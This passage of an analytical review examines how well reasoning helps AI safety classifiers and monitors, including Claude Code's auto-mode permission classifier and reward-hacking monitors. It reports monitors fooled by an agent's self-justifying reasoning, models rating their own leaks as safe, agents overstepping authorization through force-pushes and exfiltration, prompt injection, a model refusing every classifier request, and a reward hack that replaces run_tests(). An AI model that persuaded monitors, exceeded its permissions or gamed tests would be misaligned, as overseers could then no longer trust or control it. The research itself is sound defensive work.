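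Ri and colleagues also looked for swings in the reasoning between refusal and compliance. Three frontier models labeled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of chains contained at least one swing. To measure the effect of a swing, the researchers drew 100 final responses from the reasoning before it and 100 from the reasoning after it. For 71% to 92% of swings, the difference between the two sets was not statistically significant. About three quarters of all swings came when the decision was largely settled, with at least 95% of responses already in agreement. When a swing did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the decision in the direction the text suggested.

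### Stricter, more lenient or more accurate

Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, but it made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more often. None of the four improved consistently on both kinds of error. If a refusal counts as a flag, thinking raised c for the first three models, making them more lenient, and lowered it for GPT-OSS-20B, making it stricter.

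That pattern suggests a shift in criterion, but it doesn't rule out a change in d′. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones without thinking, and 55% and 25% with it. Thinking makes it miss more harmful requests but raises d′ from 0.51 to 0.80. Ri and colleagues give the error rates with thinking off only in charts, so we can't calculate d′ exactly.

They do give exact rates for another change to the reasoning, a published defence called SafePath. It starts the thinking block with "Let's think about safety first" and lets the model continue. The table shows the rates before and after this change, with d′ and c calculated from them.

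| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% → 31.8% | 6.0% → 13.5% | 0.43 → 0.63 | 1.34 → 0.79 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4% → 69.3% | 21.2% → 49.1% | 0.26 → 0.53 | 0.67 → −0.24 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7% → 68.1% | 38.5% → 71.9% | 0.36 → −0.11 | 0.11 → −0.53 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5% → 77.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% | 0.76 → 0.79 | −0.25 → −0.36 |

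The sentence made all four models stricter, much as system prompts did in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments. Its effect on d′ was inconsistent. Two models became somewhat better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, GPT-OSS-20B hardly changed, and Phi-4-Reasoning ended up refusing harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

The decision to refuse can depend heavily on what the thinking block contains. Adding one sentence at the start of the block raised Olmo-3-7B-Think's refusals of harmful requests by 40 points. The reasoning that the model writes by itself may have little effect because it seldom departs from the model's initial leaning.

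All the d′ values in the table are very low because the harmful prompts often look innocent and many of the harmless ones look harmful. The same four models have a d′ of 3.0 to 3.6 on two easier sets, the plainly harmful requests of AdvBench and the harmless ones of XSTest. A model may also recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway, so refusal rates don't measure recognition alone.

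Stronger models show similarly small changes in their overall refusal rates. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning, and the share of requests they declined changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Reasoning did change how Qwen3-32B explained its refusals. Refusals that gave no reason fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, and refusals on ethical grounds rose from 75.4% to 82.9%. As in Senthil Kumar's tests, individual decisions may have changed in both directions while the overall rate stayed stable.

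Prompting for reasoning doesn't seem to fix excessive refusals either. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), adding "Let's think step by step" produced small, mixed changes across four model families. The kind of response used in safety training mattered more. Models trained on explanations without an explicit statement of refusal answered many more harmless requests that looked harmful.

### Early verdicts and easy cases

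An early, stable verdict may simply mean the case is easy, as with a plainly harmful request. Ri and colleagues accept this and say that early readout alone is not a failure.

If ease is the explanation, answers should be harder to predict in advance on tasks where reasoning helps. The table averages Cox and colleagues' results over their five models. The AUC measures how well the probe predicts the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is right.

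| | Gain in accuracy from reasoning | AUC of the probe before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Anachronisms | +1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Sports | +9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | +9.7 points | 0.748 |

The overall pattern fits better than the details do. Reasoning helped about as much on sports as on logic, yet the sports answers were much easier to predict. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the most predictable answers, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least predictable ones. A weak model may reach its final answer almost at random, which would make the answer hard to predict even without useful reasoning.

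The ellipsis test results also fit poorly with the accuracy figures. Gemma 2 9B got 89.6% of the logic questions right with reasoning and 65.4% without. At least 27% of its correct answers should therefore change when its reasoning is removed, but no more than 20% reportedly did. The difference could be due to chance, since only 50 answers were tested, or the model may behave differently when an ellipsis replaces its reasoning than when the prompt asks for an immediate answer.

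In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect of difficulty in two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They tracked how well a probe could predict the final answer as the reasoning progressed, and how well a second model could tell from the text alone whether the first had reached an answer. On MMLU exam questions, which mostly require recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, long before the second model could find an answer in the text. On the harder GPQA questions, the probe and the second model both started near chance and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

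Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a great deal, so at least some of these apparent second thoughts reflect real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues also stopped the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high enough, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. For a classifier that often reaches its verdict early, this is more practical than switching reasoning off, because the model can still reason to the end on difficult cases.

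However, a probe can succeed without revealing a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B names several candidates before choosing one. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 97% of the time. A similar probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, compared with 19% by chance. The internal state mostly reflected what the model was about to write. With Qwen3-8B and exam questions, Han and colleagues found that the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate, so the result depends on the model, the task and the probe.

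This matters less for refusals, because the probe predicted a decision that usually came hundreds of tokens later. But the internal state at the first token could still reflect how the reasoning was about to begin.

The easiness of the cases also can't fully explain the refusal results, because the models were so often wrong. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts. It may have easily classified them as harmless because they were written to look innocent, but we would hope that reasoning could detect the disguise. A wrong early verdict that survives the reasoning is a failure, whether or not we call it rationalization. The most informative test would count how many wrong direct verdicts the reasoning corrects and how many right ones it overturns.

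### Reviewing one's own work

A model may be especially likely to defend a verdict when it judges something it has just done. Coding agents, for instance, often review their own changes before a person accepts them. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether models judge their own work more leniently. They asked ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate actions from 0 to 10 for correctness or risk.

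The researchers kept the action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, it was part of the user's message in a new conversation. In the other two conditions, the model rated it either in the same response that contained it or in a later turn of the same conversation. The researchers also varied which model produced the action, by inserting another model's work into the conversation as if the rater had written it.

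One experiment used patches that GPT-5 had written for real software problems, with tests to establish which patches worked. In a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones with a ROC AUC of 0.99. The figure fell to 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same response. If the two bell curves are equally wide, AUC and d′ are related by

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

so d′ fell from about 3.3 to 2.0 and 1.7. The model did not merely become more generous. It raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart, so lowering the threshold for rejection could not fully repair the damage.

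Other effects were larger. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared as its own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after it had itself leaked the document. All the patches in the security experiment were insecure, so it can't show whether the monitors became worse at telling secure patches from insecure ones or only more lenient.

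Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference, typically less than half a point. The bias came mainly from the structure of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had written the work itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own, the AUC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of other models' actions could therefore miss the problem.

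Khullar and colleagues varied the reasoning budget of Claude Sonnet 4 as it rated the security of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Longer reasoning did weaken it in some cases, which they suggest may be because a long chain of thought makes the model's earlier work seem less like its own. This test covered one model and one kind of task, and some combinations of model and setting showed no bias even without extra reasoning. Moving the action to a new conversation is a simpler remedy, although the model must then process the material again.

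### Persuasive explanations

A separate monitor doesn't judge its own work, but the reasoning it reads may still mislead it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested this with models whose reasoning defended breaking their written rules. A small monitor, Llama 3 8B Instruct, received the rules and the model's final answer, once with the reasoning and once without it. It sometimes correctly flagged a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. This became more common as the models' reasoning became more self-justifying.

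Even honest reasoning can have this effect. It can accurately record how the model reached its answer and still give too much weight to whatever favors that answer. A monitor that checks only whether the argument sounds sensible would then approve it.

Howe and Carroll report how often reading the reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one, but not how often it corrected a wrong one, so the net effect on the small monitor is unknown. They ran each experiment once, on test sets of about 60 items.

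A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled on at most two of 60 items. In one of them, it accepted a model's excuse for taking an immediate reward when the model had to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit. Gemini apparently reasoned before answering, so its better results could come from its reasoning, its greater ability or both.

Passing suspicious cases from a small monitor to a larger one, as OpenAI does in moderation, doesn't protect against this failure. If the agent's explanation leads the small monitor to judge a case safe, the case never reaches the larger one. Another option is to leave the agent's explanations out of the monitor's input, as Anthropic does in the coding agent Claude Code, but this also removes any admissions the agent might make.

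### Reading internal states instead of text

A probe can also serve as a monitor, and because it reads the model's internal state, it doesn't depend on what the model writes. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) compared probes with monitors that read the text. They gave harmful requests to open-weight reasoning models and tested how well each monitor could predict from the reasoning whether the final answer would be safe. The written reasoning was often a poor predictor. One model wrote that a task was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the instructions anyway.

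The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for monitors predicting one 7B model's answers on three sets of requests. F1 here measures how well a monitor identifies the safe answers, which were the minority.

| | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, trained on the reasoning text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
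| Classifier for harmful text | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The probe also outperformed GPT-4.1, the reasoning model o4-mini and seven computer science graduate students on a smaller set of 60 examples. GPT-4.1 did worse than the probe even with the probe's 100 training examples in its prompt. The students who had studied those examples did worse than those who had not, and said they had relied on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning. o4-mini's result suggests that a monitor can't always make up for unreliable text by reasoning about it.

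The probe's advantage is less consistent when measured across all thresholds instead of at a single one. For a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the area under the precision-recall curve was 54.2 for the probe and 61.1 for the best text classifier. The task also favors probes somewhat, because every monitor had to predict an answer it couldn't see, while a monitor allowed to wait can read the answer.

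These experiments also differ on how early a model decides. The probe's F1 rose steadily from about 50% before any reasoning to between 75% and 80% by the end. Chan and colleagues estimate that a reliable prediction needs about half of the reasoning. Their models had learned to reason from mathematics and science problems, with no further safety training, and their responses to harmful requests may have been less settled than those of the models Ri and colleagues tested. Part of the rise could also come from the probe getting closer to the words it has to predict, an effect that Han and colleagues identified.

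Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, defined motivated reasoning more strictly. They asked three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion. A model's reasoning counted as motivated if the model switched to the hinted option without mentioning the hint. This definition excludes cases where the model would have chosen that option anyway.

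Probes applied before the model had written anything detected this about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the entire chain of thought. Probes applied at the end did better. GPT-5-nano is a small monitor, and Mirtaheri and Belkin had removed the chains that openly mentioned the hint, which a text monitor would have caught most easily. The comparison therefore shows what probes can add when the text doesn't mention the real reason for an answer, but it is weaker evidence of how the two would compare on ordinary traffic.

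## Claude Code's two-stage check on risky actions

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which uses a Claude model to edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the developer to approve most of these actions. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a separate classifier approves or blocks them instead. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic presented it as a safer alternative to turning off all permission checks, but warned that it might still allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, then reasons only about the actions it has flagged. Anthropic has published error rates before and after the reasoning.

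### What the classifier checks

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, most actions never reach the classifier. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also skip the classifier, because developers can review them through version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Users can write rules that always allow certain commands. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, such as one allowing any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

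The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own messages or the results of its commands. Its prompt lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running untrusted code and bypassing review. It also lists exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares. The classifier then decides whether the user authorized the action. Under the prompt's rules, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized.

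The fast filter runs first, with a final instruction to "err on the side of blocking" and answer yes or no in a single token. If it flags the action, the reasoning stage receives the same prompt with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before giving a verdict. Otherwise, the action runs. The server can reuse nearly all of its earlier work on the prompt, so the additional computation is mostly the reasoning itself. Both stages ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. By November the default was Claude Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

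Auto mode reasons only about actions that its fast filter flags, so the reasoning can correct a false alarm but can't catch a dangerous action that the filter let through. The router that Zhang and colleagues built for judges, by contrast, can send any case to the reasoning judge.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode goes back to asking the user. A session would reach 20 false blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average with the fast filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

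### What the reasoning stage changes

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contains 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. The second contains 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted and an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The third contains 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, in which an agent tries to send private data to an outside destination.

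| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Exfiltration attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cleared about 810 of the fast filter's 850 false alarms, or 95%. It also let through about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the exfiltration attempts that the fast filter had caught.

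Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one in 1,000 actions were dangerous, the fast filter alone would flag about 8,600 of every 100,000 actions, and 1% of those flags would be correct. Both stages together would flag about 480, and 17% of those flags would be correct, but they would miss ten more dangerous actions.

We can calculate discriminability and the criterion from the results for ordinary and overeager actions. The table's hypothetical bottom row gives the recall the fast filter would have if a higher threshold alone reduced its false positives to 0.4%, assuming the two bell curves are equally wide.

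| | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 2.88 | −0.07 |
| Both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 3.61 | 0.85 |
| Fast filter with a higher threshold | 59% | 0.4% | 2.88 | 1.21 |

By this calculation, the full system is more lenient than the fast filter and better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. With only a higher threshold, the fast filter would have missed 41% of the overeager actions, compared with 17% for the full system. For exfiltration attempts, d′ rose similarly, from about 3.5 to 4.2.

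The evidence for this improvement is weaker than it looks in the table. There were only 52 overeager actions, so the rise in misses from 6.6% to 17% is about five actions. (No whole number of actions out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) Nine misses out of 52 are compatible with a true miss rate from 9% to 30%, and that uncertainty alone means d′ could be anywhere from 3.2 to 4.0.

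The two bell curves may also differ in width. If the evidence from dangerous actions were about 2.3 times as spread out as that from harmless ones, both results would lie on a single ROC curve, and a higher threshold would explain the whole change. That difference in spread is larger than Cacioli found in any of three models, though on a different task.

The calculation also does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two stages have different final instructions. Only the fast filter is told to lean towards blocking, and Gupta and Tanwisuth found that such wording can shift a model's criterion by itself. Auto mode also blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so even a second one-token check would have removed some false alarms and let some dangerous actions through.

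*Agentic Security*, a 2026 paper on automated security testing, analyses such two-stage systems. If the stages make independent errors, the system's recall is the product of their recalls, and its false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates. The paper warns that one model prompted in two ways tends to fail on the same inputs, and that a second stage that only repeats the first adds nothing. Auto mode uses the same model and nearly the same prompt for both stages. Its reasoning stage reverses most of the fast filter's false alarms, so it does more than repeat the filter's verdicts, but the two stages may still make some of the same mistakes.

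### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the agent then tries a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch. The classifier detects the force-push but treats the request as permission for it. In other cases, it treats approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm.

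These errors probably come from the reasoning stage, because a one-token answer can't show that a model has recognised a danger. The fast filter had flagged about three fifths of the overeager actions that got through, but the reasoning stage then released them. Reasoning can help the classifier notice that a user asked for a risky action, but it can also lead the classifier to conclude wrongly that the user gave permission.

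The classifier does much worse when requests are deliberately vague. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old branches, that did not always make clear which ones the user meant. The classifier missed 64 of 91 unauthorized actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorized ones (31.9%). That gives a d′ of about −0.06, no better than guessing. Another 93 actions, 51 of them unauthorized, were file edits that the classifier never checked.

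Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 70.3% with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks place permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic measured its false-positive rate on ordinary work, much of which looks nothing like a dangerous action. The classifier's d′ of 3.6 is therefore little evidence of how well it distinguishes deleting a user's own branch from deleting a colleague's.

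The classifier may also have lacked the information it needed. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 unauthorized actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the output of earlier commands, such as a rule that the agent may delete only the user's own files.

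Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted owner, environment and, for most tasks, software component. They had the classifiers judge the same recorded actions again. Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to two and its false blocks from 42% to 2%, which raised d′ from about −0.2 to 3.4. Making the classifier stricter or more lenient could not have reduced both kinds of error at once.

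The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be. The sample is also small, and results varied: in three runs with the original requests, Claude Code missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. The improvement is still very large. Reasoning can't supply a rule that nobody has stated, as was also the case with the small judges, which gained more from a rubric than from thinking.

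Anthropic's current documentation defines consent narrowly. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers one action. The classifier must block data exfiltration even if the user asks for it, so a user who wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Withholding the agent's explanations

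Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. For example, an agent might write that a file is certainly its own, or that the user approved the action earlier. Justifications of this kind misled the small monitor in Howe and Carroll's experiments. Anthropic also removes the results of commands, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.

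Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the command results to the input, but the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic describes adding both together, so the result doesn't show which one caused the decline. Giving the classifier only the agent's commands, without the user's messages, produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

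Withholding this material also keeps the classifier from seeing any admissions the agent makes, though Anthropic regards monitoring the agent's chain of thought as a separate, complementary safeguard. It also keeps the classifier from knowing where a detail came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have found the ID in a list or made it up.

Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same recorded actions with and without command results to measure the effect of withholding them. When the requests stated the permitted scope, the models missed 60% of unauthorized job cancellations without the results and 4% with them. A cancellation command often contains only a job number, while the earlier results show who owns the job. Knowing the owner helps only if the classifier also knows that ownership matters. With the original requests, adding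 command results did not reduce misses over all tasks (58% without them and 62% with them).

A partial solution is to give the classifier selected facts from a source that the agent doesn't control. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks the state of the project and passes the result to the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes this check and similar ones, such as whether a code repository is public. These checks were the main changes Anthropic made after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The miss rate on those attacks, some of which Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not report how the changes affected false positives.

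Some commands are dangerous in ways that their text doesn't show. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of coding agents, gives the example of a software package whose instructions include downloading model files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but it runs a program that steals data. More reasoning about the command would probably not reveal this, because the evidence is in the program, which the classifier hasn't read.

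### Comparison with human approvers

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans in August 2026, and has since extended it to the rest. It argued that people do worse than auto mode when they approve actions by hand. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

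The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise.

The study measured only recall, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Elsewhere, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. If the testers also refused 3% of harmless prompts, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, meaning they were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and very lenient. This estimate is rough because the testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through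 and asks for more independent evidence.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic had not assigned users to the modes at random, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. Neither comparison tests whether the classifier's reasoning contributed to its advantage.

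### Separating reasoning from strictness

Yang and colleagues accidentally came close to removing the reasoning stage when they replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5. The new model refused all 197 reasoning-stage requests. Claude Code blocks an action when it receives no verdict, so it blocked everything the fast filter had flagged. Misses fell from ten of 24 to one, while false blocks on a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134. Anthropic's own figures show a similar trade-off, but the difference here can't be attributed to reasoning because the model also changed.

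Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) reports a more controlled test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash read 1,094 records of coding agents' work and rated the severity of problems such as exposed passwords and unauthorized deletions from 1 to 10. When the researchers stopped the models from writing out their reasoning but kept the definitions, criteria and rating scale, the average error rose from 0.98 to 1.23 points. The rank correlation with the reference ratings fell from 0.83 to 0.75, so reasoning also helped the models put cases in the right order. Adding the models' built-in reasoning to the written reasoning did not improve the ratings further.

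This supports the view that reasoning can help such a monitor tell cases apart, but the reference ratings came from a more elaborate system of models, which may share the monitors' errors. Apollo Research also tested ratings of completed work across the whole severity scale, whereas auto mode has to judge one action before it runs and keep false alarms below 1%. Reasoning lowered safety classifiers' recall at similarly low false-alarm rates.

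The simplest test of auto mode would keep the reasoning stage's prompt but ask for a one-token answer. If false positives still fell to about 0.4% and misses stayed near 17%, the system would not need the reasoning. A fuller experiment would run one model on every action, with and without reasoning, under both the instruction to lean towards blocking and the instruction to be careful. The harmless actions should closely resemble the dangerous ones. The experiment would record a score for each action, averaged over several chains of thought when the model reasons, and compare recall at the same false-positive rate. If each condition used different actions, the experiment would need about 400 dangerous actions per condition to reliably detect a difference between missing 17% and missing 25%. Using the same actions in every condition would probably reduce that number.

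## Watching for reward hacking

A monitor for reward hacking judges whether a model did its task or found a way to score well without doing it, whereas auto mode's classifier judges whether a user would accept an action. Developers need reward hacking monitors most during reinforcement learning, because it reinforces whatever earns a high score, including cheating.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a simple example of reward hacking in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems and told it that a function called run_tests() would check each solution. If the model's code defined its own run_tests(), that definition replaced the real tests. When asked for the median of two sorted lists, the model could return a wrong answer, add a run_tests() that does nothing, and still receive the full reward.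 This kind of cheating became dominant in all ten training runs without a monitor.

Wong and colleagues count a response as a hack only if it replaces the tests and its solution is also wrong. A judge can see the replaced function by reading the code, but also has to check the solution. In pairwise judging, reasoning helped most with checking solutions.

### Clear cases and disputed ones

Language models can detect hacks in short programs very well, at least when everyone agrees on what counts as cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems, each in a folder that also held most of the tests. An agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its code or editing the test files. Several language models then judged the submissions of two agents, Codex and Claude Code, from the problem and the final code. On the 145 problems with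 sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm.

However, the perfect recall on these problems is based on only four hacks, one by Codex and three by Claude Code, and is compatible with a true miss rate of about a half. The low number of false alarms is better supported because it is based on almost 290 submissions. People reviewed mainly the submissions that at least one detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would have counted as legitimate.

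On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Six of the seven judges each made four errors on 18 submissions. Many of these cases are debatable. If a test accepts only one of several right answers, an agent that copies that answer into its code may be cheating or working around a broken test. Longer reasoning can't settle which unless someone has decided how to classify such cases.

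Gabor and colleagues told every judge to think through its analysis before giving a verdict, so their results don't show whether this step was necessary. They also expect detection to be harder in larger codebases, where other researchers have found judges less reliable.

### Long records and something to compare them with

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) found much lower accuracy on longer material. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 records of coding sessions, which average 26 turns, and 268 of the records contain a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records, with instructions to let the hacks emerge gradually, and software engineers checked them. The best monitor, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 45% when it read one record at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

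These scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for hacked records and the F1 for benign ones, although the paper also describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected. On a set split this evenly, tossing a coin would score about 50% and flagging nothing would score about 33%. A score of 45% for a capable model suggests that it flagged too few records. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, raised no false alarms on single records but missed most of the hacks.

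TRACE did not test models with reasoning turned off. Deshpande and colleagues ran every model at high reasoning effort, or with 10,000 reasoning tokens if it had no effort setting. Because the reasoning setting was fixed, GPT-5.2's 18-point gain came from what it could compare. Some of the gain may have come from flagging more readily. Claude Opus 4.5, which could benefit most from flagging more, also gained the most, 34 points in groups of ten. But comparison can also give a model useful information, since an odd way of passing a test stands out more beside several ordinary ones.

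Deshpande and colleagues read 34 randomly chosen cases for each model to see how the reasoning differed between hits and misses. When a model detected a hack, it had usually quoted the suspicious code in its reasoning and worked out the consequences, for instance that a test would always pass because it compared a value with itself. The model had also considered what a legitimate solution would look like and questioned the agent's justifications.

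In many of the misses, the monitor treated the user's acceptance of the work as proof that nothing was wrong, much as Claude Code's classifier wrongly treats a request as consent. In others, the monitor took the agent's openness about a shortcut as a sign of good faith. Monitors also dismissed hacks as ordinary bad engineering, even after the researchers made the prompt more explicit. These patterns don't show that a particular style of reasoning causes better detection, because a monitor that has detected the suspicious line will naturally quote it, whether or not writing about it affected the verdict.

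Checking a verdict with a second model might not help much either. The three best models agreed with one another on 90.9% of verdicts, about as often as repeated runs of the same model agreed (90.1%).

More reasoning seems to help a monitor that has more to read. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues tested monitors at OpenAI on a wide range of tasks, including coding problems that an agent could pass only by cheating. When a weak monitor watched a strong agent, its score rose as it reasoned more, and rose more steeply when it could read the agent's chain of thought. Wong and colleagues' judges had no chain of thought to read, because Qwen3-4B wrote its programs without reasoning first.

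Guan and colleagues score monitors by multiplying recall by the share of harmless cases left unflagged. A monitor that flags everything gets zero, but a change in strictness can still raise the score. A monitor with 50% recall and a 1% false-positive rate scores 0.50, while one with 80% recall and a 7% false-positive rate scores 0.74, although d′ is about 2.3 for both. Some of the benefit of longer reasoning could therefore come from making an overly lenient monitor stricter.

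### Asking for evidence

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured misses and false alarms separately for 22 models. Its 3,010 samples come in pairs, each with one acceptable response to a task and one that shows misbehaviour. The misbehaviour ranges from harmful answers and insecure code to accepting a user's wrong suggestion and gaming an evaluation. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. The correlation would have been much closer to −1 if the models had differed only in strictness, so they must also differ in how well they distinguish misbehaviour from acceptable responses.

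In the benchmark, the thinking version of Qwen3-4B missed far fewer cases than the instruction-following version, but DeepSeek's reasoning model and DeepSeek-v3.1 had similar miss rates. Alibaba released the two Qwen models as separate versions, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. The thinking version may also have missed fewer cases because it was stricter.

Yang and colleagues also asked monitors to support their verdicts with exact quotations. The table shows the results for the samples that involve gaming an evaluation, which are the closest to reward hacking. Each entry gives the result for a verdict alone, then for a verdict with quotations. d′ and c are calculated from the published rates.

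| | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18% → 5% | 50% → 68% | 0.92 → 1.18 | −0.46 → −1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% → 3% | 65% → 74% | 0.90 → 1.24 | −0.83 → −1.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% → 5% | 55% → 75% | 0.68 → 0.97 | −0.47 → −1.16 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38% → 22% | 47% → 48% | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.12 → −0.36 |

All four monitors became stricter, and three of them wrongly flagged at least two thirds of the acceptable responses. Their d′ also rose, so they seem to have become somewhat better at telling the cases apart, although bell curves of unequal width could produce the same rises. Across all three categories of misbehaviour combined, d′ rose only for Qwen3-14B and fell slightly for the others.

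Justifying a verdict is also different from reasoning before giving it. The prompt required the monitor to give its yes-or-no verdict before the quotations, so the quotations, like ThinkGuard's explanations, could not affect the verdict.

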